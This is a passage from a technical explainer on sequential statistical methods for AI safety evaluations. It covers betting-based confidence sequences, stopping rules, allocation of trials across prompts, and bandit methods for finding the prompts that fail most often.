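The wealth is easy to calculate by hand. It starts at 1, and if the first four trials are a pass, a pass, a failure and a pass, it changes to 1.042, 1.086, 0.217 and then 0.226. In a longer run with a single failure at trial 30, the wealth changes as follows.

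| Trial | Results since the previous row | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 29 passes | 3.31 |
| 30 | 1 failure | 0.66 |
| 60 | 30 passes | 2.28 |
| 100 | 40 passes | 11.9 |
| 112 | 12 passes | 19.5 |
| 113 | 1 pass | 20.3, so the prompt clears |

If the budget had run out at trial 60, the evaluator could still have reported the highest wealth so far, 3.31. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains that one divided by this maximum is a valid p-value, here 0.30, and that the experimenter may report it and continue the same experiment.

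### From bets to a confidence sequence

The same method gives an interval for θ. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, imagine a separate game against every candidate rate m, all played on the same results. After each trial, the interval contains the candidates against which the bettor's wealth has not yet reached 20. Only one of these games is against the true θ, and by Ville's inequality the bettor's wealth in that game reaches 20 in at most 5% of runs. The true θ therefore stays inside every interval, from the first trial to the last, with probability at least 95%. A series of intervals with this property is called a confidence sequence.

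The bettor still has to decide which rate to back in each game. A simple choice is to spread the starting money evenly over all values of q from 0 to 1 and let each share grow or shrink by its own multipliers. After n trials without a failure, the total wealth against candidate m is 1/((n + 1)(1 − m)^n). Setting it equal to 20 gives the upper bound

U = 1 − (0.05/(n + 1))^(1/n).

The fixed-sample bound is the same formula without the n + 1.

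| Trials, all passed | Fixed-sample 95% upper bound | Upper end of the 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 42% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Much of this difference comes from money wasted on rates such as 50%. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a paper on testing image classifiers, uses a standard bet that puts more money near 0% and 100%. That bet would lower the bound after 100 clean trials from 7.3% to 5.7%. An evaluator who only wants to know whether θ is below a limit can do better still by placing all the money on rates below that limit.

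### The price in extra trials

The next table gives the trial at which each rule clears a prompt for a limit of 5%. Every rule keeps false clearances at or below 5%, but the first does so only if the evaluator chooses the number of trials in advance.

| Rule | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bound, fixed number of trials | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| All money on q = 0% | 59 | never | never |
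| All money on q = 1% | 73 | 113 | 153 |
| Money spread evenly over q from 0% to 5% | 88 | 134 | 174 |

Checking after every trial requires no extra trials on a prompt that never fails, if the bettor bets on a failure rate of zero. But a single failure then loses all the bettor's money, and the prompt can never clear. The bets in the other two rows take 14 or 29 extra trials because they leave the bettor able to recover from a failure.

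When the true θ is 1%, the logarithm of a bettor's wealth grows by an average of kl(1%, 5%) = 0.0247 per trial if they bet on 1%. Clearing the prompt therefore takes about ln 20 / 0.0247 ≈ 121 trials, compared with 113 for the SPRT and 181 for the fixed test with both error rates at 5%. The betting test takes slightly longer than the SPRT because it keeps running when a good prompt starts badly, whereas the SPRT wrongly flags about 3% of such prompts.

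The betting test doesn't stop early on bad prompts either. The wealth shrinks towards zero and the trials continue until the budget runs out, so an evaluator who wants to flag bad prompts needs another bet, against "θ is at most 5%". For example, a bet on θ = 15% triples the wealth with each failure and loses about a tenth of it with each pass. Three failures in the first three trials bring the wealth to 27, which is enough to flag the prompt.

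The choice of q also affects which good prompts the test can clear. A bettor who backs only 1% makes no progress when θ is 2.5%, where the SPRT's sum also has no tendency to rise or fall. The spread bet still grows at that rate, by about 0.008 per trial in the long run, because some of the money is on rates near 2.5%. But every bet becomes slow as θ approaches the limit. At θ = 4.5%, even a bettor who knew the true rate would need about 11,000 trials on average.

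Most evaluators will therefore cap the number of trials. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an evaluator who commits to a cap in advance can use a threshold below 1/α. Suppose the bettor backs 1% and the cap is 90 trials. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 11.39 then clears a clean prompt after 59 trials instead of 73, and the false-clearance rate is still only 4.8%. The evaluator has to keep to the cap, because continuing to trial 100 with this threshold would raise the error rate to 6.7%.

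### When the results choose the hypothesis

E-processes have another advantage over the SPRT when the results determine what the evaluator tests. *CONSOL*, which stops sampling answers to a question once one answer leads the next by three votes, has this problem because the leading answer can change during the run. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, solve it by running a separate bet for each answer that appears, against the claim that the model gives that answer at most half the time. The first answer to appear gets half of the permitted 5% error, the second gets a sixth, the third gets a twelfth, and the total never exceeds 5%.

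With well-chosen bets, certifying an answer that the model gives 90% of the time takes about 10 responses, and certifying one that it gives 60% of the time takes about 180. Of the answers that the method certified, 94.5% were correct, compared with 88.9% for an earlier method. The method certifies only how often the model gives an answer, so it will quickly certify a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

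Wald's test loses its guarantee in this setting because the hypotheses change whenever a new answer takes the lead. Singh and Chowdhury attribute the failure partly to checking after every response, but Wald designed the test for that, and its error bounds allow for it.

### A stopping rule for violation rates

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses a confidence sequence to decide whether a model should answer a question at all. The procedure samples answers to the question one at a time, and an automatic verifier labels each one valid or a violation, such as a made-up fact. After n answers it calculates the share of violations and a margin of error,

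r = √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is the permitted error probability. The question is "feasible" if the share plus r is at or below the limit, and "infeasible" if the share minus r is above it. A question that reaches the maximum number of samples without either result is "undecided". The system gives the user a fresh answer only if the question is feasible.

Mohandas tested the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with a limit of 40%, a maximum of 40 samples and δ = 5%. The procedure classified all the easy questions as feasible, using 9.3 samples on average. It classified all the hard ones, which included questions about future events, as infeasible, using 6.1 on average. The medium questions split evenly between feasible and infeasible and took 14.7 samples on average.

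These averages do not fit the published formula. At a limit of 40%, the formula requires at least 17 samples without a violation to call a question feasible, and at least 7 violations in a row to call one infeasible. The reported averages for easy and hard questions are below these minimums, so the experiment must have used a different rule, and its results can't confirm the guarantee.

The three verdicts suit safety testing because they let an evaluator admit that the budget was too small. The margin is much less suitable. The formula requires 1,222 trials without a failure for a limit of 5%, and about 32,300 for a limit of 1%. The bets above need only 73 or 88 trials for the 5% limit. This is because the margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for as much random variation as a 50% failure rate would produce. The margin therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whereas a bound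 designed for pass-fail data shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n when there are no failures.

Mohandas prefers Hoeffding's inequality because the verifier may be imperfect. But an imperfect verifier still labels each sample pass or fail, so a betting test on those labels is valid under the same assumptions. Both methods assume independent samples, and neither corrects the verifier's mistakes.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

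An evaluator who wants an estimate of the failure rate rather than a verdict can stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide. With an ordinary 95% interval, this takes about 1,540 trials on a prompt that fails half the time, 550 on one that fails 10% of the time, and 72 on one that never fails.

This is almost the reverse of what an evaluator needs to enforce a limit. The SPRT in the earlier example usually flags a prompt with a 50% failure rate within eight trials, and the other 1,500 would only measure that rate more precisely. The prompt that never fails gets 72 trials, which is too few to show that its rate is below 1%. Precision is a sensible goal for describing a model or comparing it with another, but to enforce a limit, the evaluator needs a rule that stops when the interval lies entirely on one side of it.

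Arviv and colleagues at IBM measured how much precision-based stopping could save on large benchmarks, using data from 206 models that answer questions about images. They use a group-sequential test, in which the evaluator fixes the number of checks in advance and applies the same stricter threshold at each one. With five checks, each uses a significance level of about 1.6% instead of 5%. Stopping when the interval reached ±2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. Reaching ±2 points took about 30% of the samples, and reaching ±1.5 points took about half.

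Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs of models. Their method separated 76% of the pairs with 95% confidence, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%. The sequential method had an advantage because it could use all 14,400 questions in the benchmark when a pair was close. The savings come from asking fewer different questions, so they don't show how many times to repeat one prompt.

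### Does the stopping rule matter at all?

Many Bayesian statisticians would reject the premise of this section. They start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about θ before testing, and update it with the results to get the posterior. The probability of a particular sequence with k failures in n trials is θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k). A stopping rule that depends only on the results adds no factor involving θ to this formula, so it can't change the posterior. Defenders of this idea, called the stopping rule principle, argue that the evaluator's private intentions shouldn't change what the data mean.

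Suppose two evaluators each see one failure in 93 trials. One planned to run 93 trials, and the other checked after every trial and stopped when the ordinary bound fell below 5%. If both began by treating all values of θ as equally likely, both put the probability that θ is above 5% at 4.8%.

Frequentists reply that a guarantee describes how often a procedure goes wrong. On a prompt at the limit, the first evaluator's procedure falsely clears the prompt 5.0% of the time. The second evaluator's procedure has falsely cleared it 7.5% of the time by trial 93, and the rate keeps rising if testing continues. Although the two evaluators have the same results, an outsider who wants to know how often such clearances are wrong has good reason to ask which procedure produced them.

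The Bayesian figure has its own guarantee if the values of θ across prompts follow the prior. In that case, fewer than 5% of the prompts that the second evaluator clears will be above the limit, however often they check. But the prior in the example is generous. It puts 95% of its weight above the limit, mostly on rates such as 30% or 60%, which 92 passes in 93 trials easily rule out. It is much harder to tell a rate of 2% from one of 5% or 6%.

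The result is much less reassuring under a prior that puts half the weight on rates just above 5% and spreads the other half evenly between 0% and 5%. The same data then leave a 17% probability that θ is above the limit. The spread bet also supports caution, since its wealth after one failure in 93 trials is only 4.9, well short of 20. The wealth is this low because the bet is measured against 5% itself, the hardest rate to rule out.

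The two approaches are closer than the dispute suggests, because the wealth of the spread bet is also a Bayes factor. It is how many times more probable the data are if the rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 5% than if it is exactly 5%. An evaluator who stops when this factor reaches 20 can interpret it in Bayesian terms and still keep false clearances at or below 5%. When regulators or the public will rely on a clearance, this rule is safer than a posterior probability alone, because they may not share the developer's prior.

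### Optstop, a Bayesian stopping tool

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published optstop, a stopping tool based on the Bayesian argument. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the tool, which works with the institute's evaluation software. Optstop can end a live evaluation early or analyse a completed one to find where it would have stopped.

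For each prompt, Optstop calculates a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, from the repeated trials on that prompt. For each group of prompts, usually those for one model on one task, it estimates the average rate with a hierarchical model, which treats the prompts' rates as draws from a common distribution. It stops testing a prompt or group once its interval is narrower than a chosen width. Optstop uses 97% intervals by default, and the paper's main tests use a width of 5 percentage points.

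A second criterion deals with intervals that stay wide. Optstop records the interval's width at each update and fits a straight line to the most recent values, 15 by default. If the line is almost flat, and the recent slopes do not suggest that the width is starting to shrink faster, the tool treats the interval as stable and stops. Stopping on this criterion means only that more trials are adding little precision, and the interval may still be far too wide to support a decision.

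The third part is a safeguard for rare events. When the estimated score is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and makes the flatness test five times stricter. A target of 5 points in effect becomes 1 point. This is meant to avoid concluding too early that a model can't do something when it occasionally can.

The safeguard applies only to low scores, so whether it helps in a safety test depends on whether the evaluator counts a pass or a failure as 1. If a pass counts as 1, a model that fails 1% of the time scores 99%, and the safeguard does not apply. An evaluator looking for rare failures should therefore count a failure as 1.

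#### The main validation

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions, repeated 10 times, for about 2,000 planned trials. The three pass-fail settings used GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems (about 5% correct) and GPT-4o on two sets of multiple-choice questions (about 50% and 83%). The other six used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on writing tasks, with different limits on response length. The tool let every evaluation run to the end and recorded where it would have stopped.

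| Type of score | Trials removed | Average removed | Average change in the score (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 59% to 84% | 73% | 0.006 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 10 | 57% to 92% | 75% | 0.001 |
| Continuous | 93% to 97% | 95% | 0.011 |

Optstop would have stopped early in all nine settings, and the largest change in any score was 0.022. A combined analysis estimated the average effect of stopping early at 0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to 0.003. Three of the nine settings, including two of the three pass-fail ones, were too noisy on their own to establish that the change was negligible.

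The validation supports using optstop to estimate average scores with fewer trials, but it didn't test the safeguard for scores below 1%, which matters most for rare failures, because the lowest score was about 5%. With default settings, the stability criterion would not have stopped any of the nine evaluations. Pilditch tested that criterion separately on simulated data, with a flatness threshold 100 times looser, and it removed 75% to 81% of trials regardless of the target width.

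#### The test of the safeguard

Pilditch tested the safeguard on simulated pass-fail data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true value. With the default multiplier of five, it continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. With multipliers of 10 and 50, it used 1,590 to 1,920 of the 2,000 trials for little further gain.

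However, in this test the safeguard applied to scores below 10%, whereas the default threshold is 1%. The unprotected run stopped with an estimate of 2.7%. If the tool compares that same estimate with the threshold, the default settings would not have activated the safeguard, and the run would still have stopped at 120 trials. An evaluator who expects failure rates around 1% should raise the threshold well above the rate they want to detect.

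#### What the intervals cover

In a separate simulation with known true rates, Pilditch checked how often the intervals contained the true rate. Nominal 94% intervals contained it about 80% of the time when it was between 10% and 90%, 78% of the time when it was 5% or 95%, and never when it was exactly 0% or 100%.

The simulation used fixed numbers of trials, so early stopping did not cause this shortfall. A likely cause is that the interval describes the average rate of the prompts in the test, but the simulation compared it with the average of the population from which it drew those prompts. The choice of prompts and the randomness of the trials contributed equally to the error in this design, and an interval that accounts only for the randomness of the trials would contain the population average about 82% of the time. An evaluator can therefore trust the interval more for the prompts tested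 than for all the prompts users might send.

The result at exactly 0% has a different cause. For numerical stability, the model's minimum rate for any prompt is 0.25%, so no interval can contain zero. This makes the tool unsuitable for failure-rate limits near or below 0.25%, however many trials the evaluator runs.

Pilditch also replayed the pass-fail and continuous evaluations with the questions in different orders, and all 90 intervals from the shortened runs contained the full run's estimate. An interval is much more likely to contain that estimate than the true rate, because each shortened run is part of the full run.

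The stopping rule principle doesn't fully cover optstop either, because optstop's prior for each prompt depends on the results so far, which strict Bayesian inference doesn't allow. The paper acknowledges this but argues that the prior's influence fades as trials accumulate, and that the important decisions are based on the group-level model, whose prior is fixed.

In the pass-fail settings of the main validation, the savings came from the group level. A prompt's own interval is still more than 20 points wide after 10 identical pass-fail results, so no prompt in those settings could have reached a 5-point target within its 10 repetitions. The evaluation of GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped after 318 trials on 200 questions, or about 1.6 trials per question. That was enough to estimate the average to within a few points, but it left each question's θ almost unknown.

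## Dividing trials among prompts to estimate an overall rate

An evaluator who wants only the overall failure rate can often use very few trials per prompt, as optstop did. The best way to divide a budget depends on whether more prompts are available and how much θ varies between prompts.

### More prompts or more trials per prompt

Suppose an evaluator draws M prompts at random from a large population, runs n independent trials on each, and estimates the overall failure rate by the share of trials that fail. The variance of this estimate is

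Var = σ_b²/M + σ_w²/(Mn).

The between-prompt variance σ_b² is the variance of θ across the population, and the within-prompt variance σ_w² is the average of θ(1 − θ). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise, respectively. Repeating the same prompts reduces only the error from prediction noise, while adding prompts reduces the error from both.

With a fixed total of B = Mn trials, the variance is (nσ_b² + σ_w²)/B, which grows with n, so one trial per prompt is best if new prompts require no extra time or money. For example, if 90% of prompts in a population have θ = 0.1% and 10% have θ = 50%, the overall rate is 5.1%. The evaluator can divide 1,000 trials among prompts from this population in several ways.

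| Prompts | Trials per prompt | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 50 | 3.4 points |

With 20 prompts, the estimate depends mostly on how many bad prompts happen to be in the sample, and repeating each prompt more times can't correct that.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompt templates. Unlimited repetition would divide the variance of a single-run score by at most 1 + σ_w²/σ_b². The median of this limit across models was 1.34, so repeats could narrow the median model's confidence interval by at most 14%. The limit was low because about 80% of problems either passed all five runs or failed all five. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and higher temperatures would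 probably raise the limit.

### When repeats pay

Repeats become worthwhile when prompts are expensive, for example because an expert has to write and check each one. If a new prompt costs c_p and a trial costs c_t, the budget is M(c_p + n c_t), and the variance is lowest at

n = √(σ_w² c_p / (σ_b² c_t)).

In the example population, if a prompt costs as much as 100 trials, the best n is about 11. At the same relative cost, it would be about 5 on the programming benchmark, where σ_w²/σ_b² was about 0.28. Zhou and colleagues conclude that repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs more than 3.5 runs, the point where the formula for n passes 1. But n must be a whole number, and two runs per problem are better than one only when a problem costs more than about seven runs.

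Repeats are also necessary when the evaluator wants the rate for a fixed set of prompts and not for a wider population. The test then includes every prompt of interest, so the between-prompt term disappears and the variance is σ_w²/(Mn). Suppose the evaluator runs 10 trials on each of 100 prompts, 90 with a rate of 0.1% and 10 with a rate of 50%. The standard error is 0.5 percentage points for those 100 prompts and 1.6 points for the population they came from. Treating all the trials as independent draws from one pool gives neither figure. On the programming benchmark, an interval computed this way was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set.

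Most collections of harmful prompts are closer to a fixed set, because their authors chose the prompts by hand rather than sampling them from real traffic. The smaller standard error is then correct, but only for claims about the collection itself.

Finally, some quantities can't be estimated without repeated trials, whatever the prompts cost. One trial per prompt can't show how many prompts exceed a limit or how bad the worst one is. It also can't separate σ_b² from σ_w². To separate them, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem.

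### Neyman allocation

For a fixed set, the evaluator can do better than giving every prompt the same number of trials. If prompt i gets n_i trials, and the estimate is the average of the prompts' observed failure rates, its variance is

Var = (1/M²) Σ θ_i(1 − θ_i)/n_i.

One more trial on prompt i reduces its term in the sum by θ_i(1 − θ_i)/(n_i(n_i + 1)), or roughly θ_i(1 − θ_i)/n_i². If this gain were larger for one prompt than for another, moving a trial to it would lower the variance. At the best allocation the gains are therefore about equal, which happens when

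n_i is proportional to √(θ_i(1 − θ_i)).

This is Neyman allocation, named after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that, for whole numbers of trials, giving each successive trial to the prompt with the largest gain is exactly optimal. The paper also identifies this as the Huntington–Hill rule, which the United States uses to divide House seats among the states.

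For the 100 prompts above, the square root is 0.0316 for each of the 90 prompts at 0.1% and 0.5 for each of the 10 at 50%. The square roots add up to 2.84 for the first group and 5 for the second, so the 10 prompts at 50% get 5/7.84, or about 64%, of the trials.

| 1,000 trials | Equal allocation | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on each of the 10 prompts at 50% | 10 | 64 |
| Trials on each of the 90 prompts at 0.1% | 10 | 4 |
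| Standard error of the overall rate | 0.51 points | 0.25 points |
| 95% upper bound on θ for one of the 90, if all its trials pass | 26% | 53% |

The variance falls by a factor of 4.2, so equal allocation would need about 4,200 trials to be as precise. The gain depends on how much the prompts differ, and there is no gain if they all have the same θ.

As the last row of the table shows, most of the trials go to prompts that ten trials each would already show to be unacceptable, and the evaluator learns even less about each of the other 90. Neyman allocation is the right way to estimate an average precisely, but it is a poor way to clear individual prompts. Morikawa and colleagues warn of a similar problem with groups that matter for safety or fairness but have low variance, and recommend a minimum number of trials for each group.

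### The trap in learning θ along the way

Neyman's formula depends on the values of θ, which the evaluator doesn't know. The evaluator can estimate them by running a few pilot trials on each prompt, then put the observed rates into the formula. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for grounding AI evaluation in a theory of capability, proposes such a two-step procedure. But if a prompt has no failures in the pilot, its estimated rate and variance are both zero, so the formula gives it no more trials.

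Suppose that all 100 prompts have θ = 5% and the pilot has five trials per prompt. About 77 prompts pass all five trials, and the other 23 share the rest of the budget. The estimates for the 77 therefore stay at zero, while those for the 23 settle near 5%. This puts the estimated overall rate near 1.1%, less than a quarter of the true value, and a larger budget doesn't correct it. The error is dangerous in a safety test because it makes the model look safer than it is.

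Morikawa and colleagues simulated five groups of examples with error rates from 2% to 35%. A rule that always sampled the group with the largest estimated gain had a mean squared error 5 to 79 times that of Neyman allocation with known variances. For equal allocation, the ratio was only 1.4 to 1.5. In a test on real comments, labelled by whether a text classifier had judged them correctly, the same rule's error was 1.8 times that of the ideal allocation with 100 labels and 34 times with 2,000. These tests sampled different examples within each group, whereas an evaluator repeats one prompt, but the arithmetic is the same.

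There are several ways to keep testing a prompt that had no failures in the pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds half a success and half a failure to each group's pilot results. After ten passes, the estimated failure rate is 4.5% instead of zero, and the prompt gets about 40% as many further trials as one that fails half the time. This is safe but gives up much of the benefit. With 5,000 trials on the 100 prompts in the earlier example, including a pilot of ten each, it would cut the variance by a little over 40% compared with equal allocation, whereas allocating by known rates would cut it by 76%. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adds a constant, 0.75 by default, to every square root, which guarantees each example at least 60% of the largest share.

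TS-Neyman, the method of Morikawa and colleagues, uses Thompson sampling to choose which group to sample next. Before each trial, it randomly draws a plausible variance for every group from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then samples the group with the largest resulting gain. A group with few results has a wide range of plausible variances, so the method sometimes draws a high one and gives that group another trial. The error stayed within about 15% of the ideal in the simulation and within 8% on the real comments.

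*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits a distribution of pass rates to the whole pilot, then estimates each prompt's variance from that distribution and the prompt's own results. A prompt with no failures gets a small estimated variance if most other prompts also had none, and a larger one if moderate failure rates are common. Every prompt also receives at least one new trial after the pilot. The method averages the pilot and the later trials separately, then combines the two averages with weights fixed in advance. Each average is correct in expectation, so the combination is too. In the example with 100 prompts that each fail 5% of the time, the 77 with no pilot failures would fail 5% of their new trials on average, so the estimate would no longer stay near 1.1%.

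Shen and colleagues tested the method with six Qwen models on mathematics, science and programming problems, using 1,024 responses per problem to establish the true rates. Compared with equal allocation, the method cut the variance by 13% on average with 8 trials per problem and by 34% with 64. Using the pilot rates directly cut it by at most 8.5%, even with settings chosen in hindsight, while using the true rates would have cut it by about 60%. Waiting for the pilot to finish also takes time, and the method was worth using only with at least 16 trials per problem. For evaluators with smaller budgets, giving every prompt the same number of trials is the better choice.

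### Counting the prompts above a threshold

Estimating how many prompts in a fixed set produce the behaviour of interest with a probability above some threshold calls for a different allocation. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate this number in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. They start with a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, for each prompt's probability. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and r of n trials show the behaviour, the posterior is Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

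γ is the probability, under this posterior, that the prompt's failure rate is above the threshold. The expected number of prompts above the threshold is the sum of the γ values, and its variance is the sum of γ(1 − γ). A prompt adds most to the variance when γ is near one half, meaning the evaluator can't yet tell which side of the threshold it is on. Neyman allocation gives the highest priority to a prompt that fails half the time, but here such a prompt soon adds little to the variance, because a few trials show that its failure rate is far from a threshold such as 5%.

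The algorithm treats choosing the next prompt as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each prompt is a machine, and the reward is the reduction in the variance of the count. The expected reduction depends on the unknown probability that the next trial shows the behaviour. The greedy version uses the posterior mean for this probability, and the Thompson version uses a random draw from the posterior. The baseline, round-robin, cycles through the prompts in order.

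Longjohn and colleagues compared the three rules on two tasks, with 1,000 runs of each. Each run had a budget averaging 50 trials per prompt and drew from a stored pool of at least 100 labelled responses per prompt.

| | Pairwise preferences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended requests | 100 harmful ones from JailbreakBench |
| Behaviour of interest | A judge model prefers GPT-4o mini's answer to GPT-4.1 nano's | GPT-4o mini refuses |
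| Threshold | 75% | 95% |
| Prior | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
| Most probable count above the threshold | 23 | 94 |
| Benefit from adaptive allocation | Variance of the count fell faster | No significant advantage |

On the preference task, the expected count was stable after an average of about 35 trials per prompt under both adaptive rules, but was still falling after 50 under round-robin. The greedy rule was slightly more efficient than Thompson sampling, so the extra exploration didn't help.

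The refusal task is closer to a safety evaluation, but it gave the adaptive rules almost no differences between prompts to exploit. The model refused nearly all the prompts almost every time, so the task was to determine whether its refusal rate on each was really above 95%. With the paper's prior, the probability of this is about 70% after ten refusals in a row and about 98% after 50. Because these prompts all needed similarly long runs of refusals, the adaptive rules spread most trials evenly, much as round-robin does. About six of the 100 prompts were below the threshold, so even an algorithm that could identify and skip them immediately would free only about 6% of the budget.

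Simulations with known rates support this explanation. When all 100 prompts were almost always refused, or almost never, the three rules performed alike. When half were almost always refused and half were refused 75% of the time, the adaptive rules quickly ruled out the second group and found the true count much sooner. When 95 prompts were safe and five were refused 93% of the time, just below the threshold, the variance fell at about the same speed under all three rules. But the probability assigned to the true count kept rising under the adaptive rules, while it levelled off under round-robin.

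Adaptive allocation is therefore most useful for a model with moderate failure rates on many prompts. For a model that refuses nearly everything, an evaluator loses little by running the same number of trials on each prompt, which is simpler to do in parallel. Repeated trials were still useful on the refusal task. The model refused 98 of the 100 prompts at temperature 0, and testing only at that setting would have missed about four prompts that it answered more than 5% of the time.

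### Valid intervals when earlier results choose the prompts

Choosing prompts adaptively also biases the raw share of trials that fail. If an evaluator samples the 100 prompts from the earlier example in Neyman's proportions, each trial has a 6.4% chance of using any particular bad prompt and a 0.4% chance of using any particular good one. About 32% of trials then fail, although the overall failure rate is 5.1%.

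The remedy is to weight each result by 1/(Mq), where q is the evaluator's probability of choosing that prompt. A failure on one of the ten bad prompts counts as 0.16 of a failure, and a failure on one of the 90 good ones counts as 2.5. The expected weighted average is 5.1%, even if q changes after every trial, provided the evaluator sets q before seeing the next result. The evaluator can then bet on the weighted results to obtain a confidence sequence, which allows stopping at any time.

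*CELEUS* (2026) applies this idea to large question sets and adds predictions from a smaller surrogate model. Each round starts with an estimate based on the results for labelled questions and the predictions for the rest. The method then labels one more question and adds the difference between its result and its prediction to the estimate, weighted by the inverse of the question's selection probability. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the predictions are bad, so poor predictions increase the number of labels needed but don't invalidate the interval. The method favours questions with uncertain predictions, but it gives every remaining question at least 40% of its probability under uniform sampling. This floor prevents a single result on a rarely chosen question from having a very large weight.

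In a simulation, 95% intervals from *CELEUS* missed the true value in 2% of runs. Those from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it in 16%, because Cer-Eval used the same results both to group the questions and to calculate the interval. On three benchmarks of 68,000 to 128,000 questions, *CELEUS* needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than a standard betting method to reach an interval 5 points wide. Much of this reduction came from better use of the results already collected, as a version with uniform sampling and no surrogate needed 37% to 46% fewer labels. Adding the surrogate and adaptive sampling reduced the remaining labels by 18% to 37%.

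The paper also measured the average toxicity of one model's continuations of 99,442 prompts. To get an interval 5 points wide, *CELEUS* needed 529 labels and the standard method needed about 746. This comparison may overstate the advantage of *CELEUS*, since the authors chose the probability floor after trying five values on the same data. An interval that wide is also too coarse for a safety decision when the average score is only 4.7 on a scale of 0 to 100.

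*CELEUS* has two limitations for repeated trials. It assumes that each prompt has one fixed result, so it never returns to a prompt to estimate θ. This matters little for a pool of 100,000 prompts, where the randomness in single responses averages out, but it would add a standard error of 1.6 points in the example with 100 prompts. Also, the model under test answered every question beforehand in the main experiments, so the method saved labels but not trials. It therefore helps most when people judge the responses.

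Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing questions adaptively can make a valid interval shrink more slowly. They use earlier models' results to predict how likely a new model is to answer each question correctly, then choose questions that should produce the most evidence against the two ends of the current interval. As in Neyman allocation, the best selection probabilities in a simplified version of their betting method are proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer.

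Adaptive choice can hurt the betting method because a bettor must never risk more than their whole wealth. If a question is selected with a tenth of its uniform probability, its result counts ten times as much, so the bettor has to cut every bet to about a tenth in case that result goes against them. In a simulation with 500 questions, the betting method performed much worse with adaptive choice than with uniform sampling, even though it was given the true probabilities. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) gives an example in which Neyman allocation labels one prompt a sixth as often as another. The prompt labelled less often then restricts the safe bet eleven times as much, although its harmful outcome has a probability of only 0.5%.

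Hsu and Shekhar also tested rules that mix adaptive and uniform sampling, using predicted probabilities in five simulated settings. No rule was best in all five, but betting with uniform sampling was competitive in each. *Are We Testing Too Much?* notes that adaptive selection slows an evaluation by forcing it into rounds, and makes models harder to compare because each model gets a different set of questions. Uniform sampling is therefore a sensible default for estimating an overall failure rate, and an adaptive rule should beat it on pilot data before an evaluator adopts it.

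## Finding the prompts that fail most often

A model's overall failure rate doesn't show which prompts fail most often. Finding them is another bandit problem, in which each prompt is an arm of the slot machine, each trial is a pull, and each failure counts as a payout. The "best arm" in the bandit papers is therefore the prompt with the highest failure rate.

Most bandit research concerns a gambler who wants to win as much as possible while playing. An evaluator only needs to know at the end which prompts fail most often, so the number of failures along the way doesn't matter. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos illustrate the difference in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*. In a trial for a severe disease, patients suffer from every bad choice, but a cosmetics company testing products cares only about the one it finally sells. The two aims need different algorithms, and *On the Complexity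 of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) reports that strategies designed for the gambler do poorly at finding the best arm with a fixed number of pulls.

### What the evaluator wants to find

| Goal | Name in the bandit literature | When the evaluator can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt with the highest θ | Best-arm identification | One prompt is clearly worse than every other |
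| Every prompt above a limit | Thresholding | Every prompt is clearly on one side of the limit |
| Any one prompt above the limit | Good-arm identification | One prompt is clearly above the limit |

*An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) describes best-arm identification as a contest and thresholding as an exam, because best-arm identification compares prompts with each other, while thresholding compares each prompt with a set threshold.

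For each goal, the evaluator can fix either the confidence or the budget. With fixed confidence, the evaluator chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of a wrong answer, and the algorithm runs trials until it can guarantee that the chance is no higher than δ. With a fixed budget, the evaluator chooses the number of trials, and the algorithm allocates them to make a wrong answer as unlikely as possible. That chance depends on the unknown failure rates, so the evaluator usually can't state it.

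### The fewest trials that any method needs

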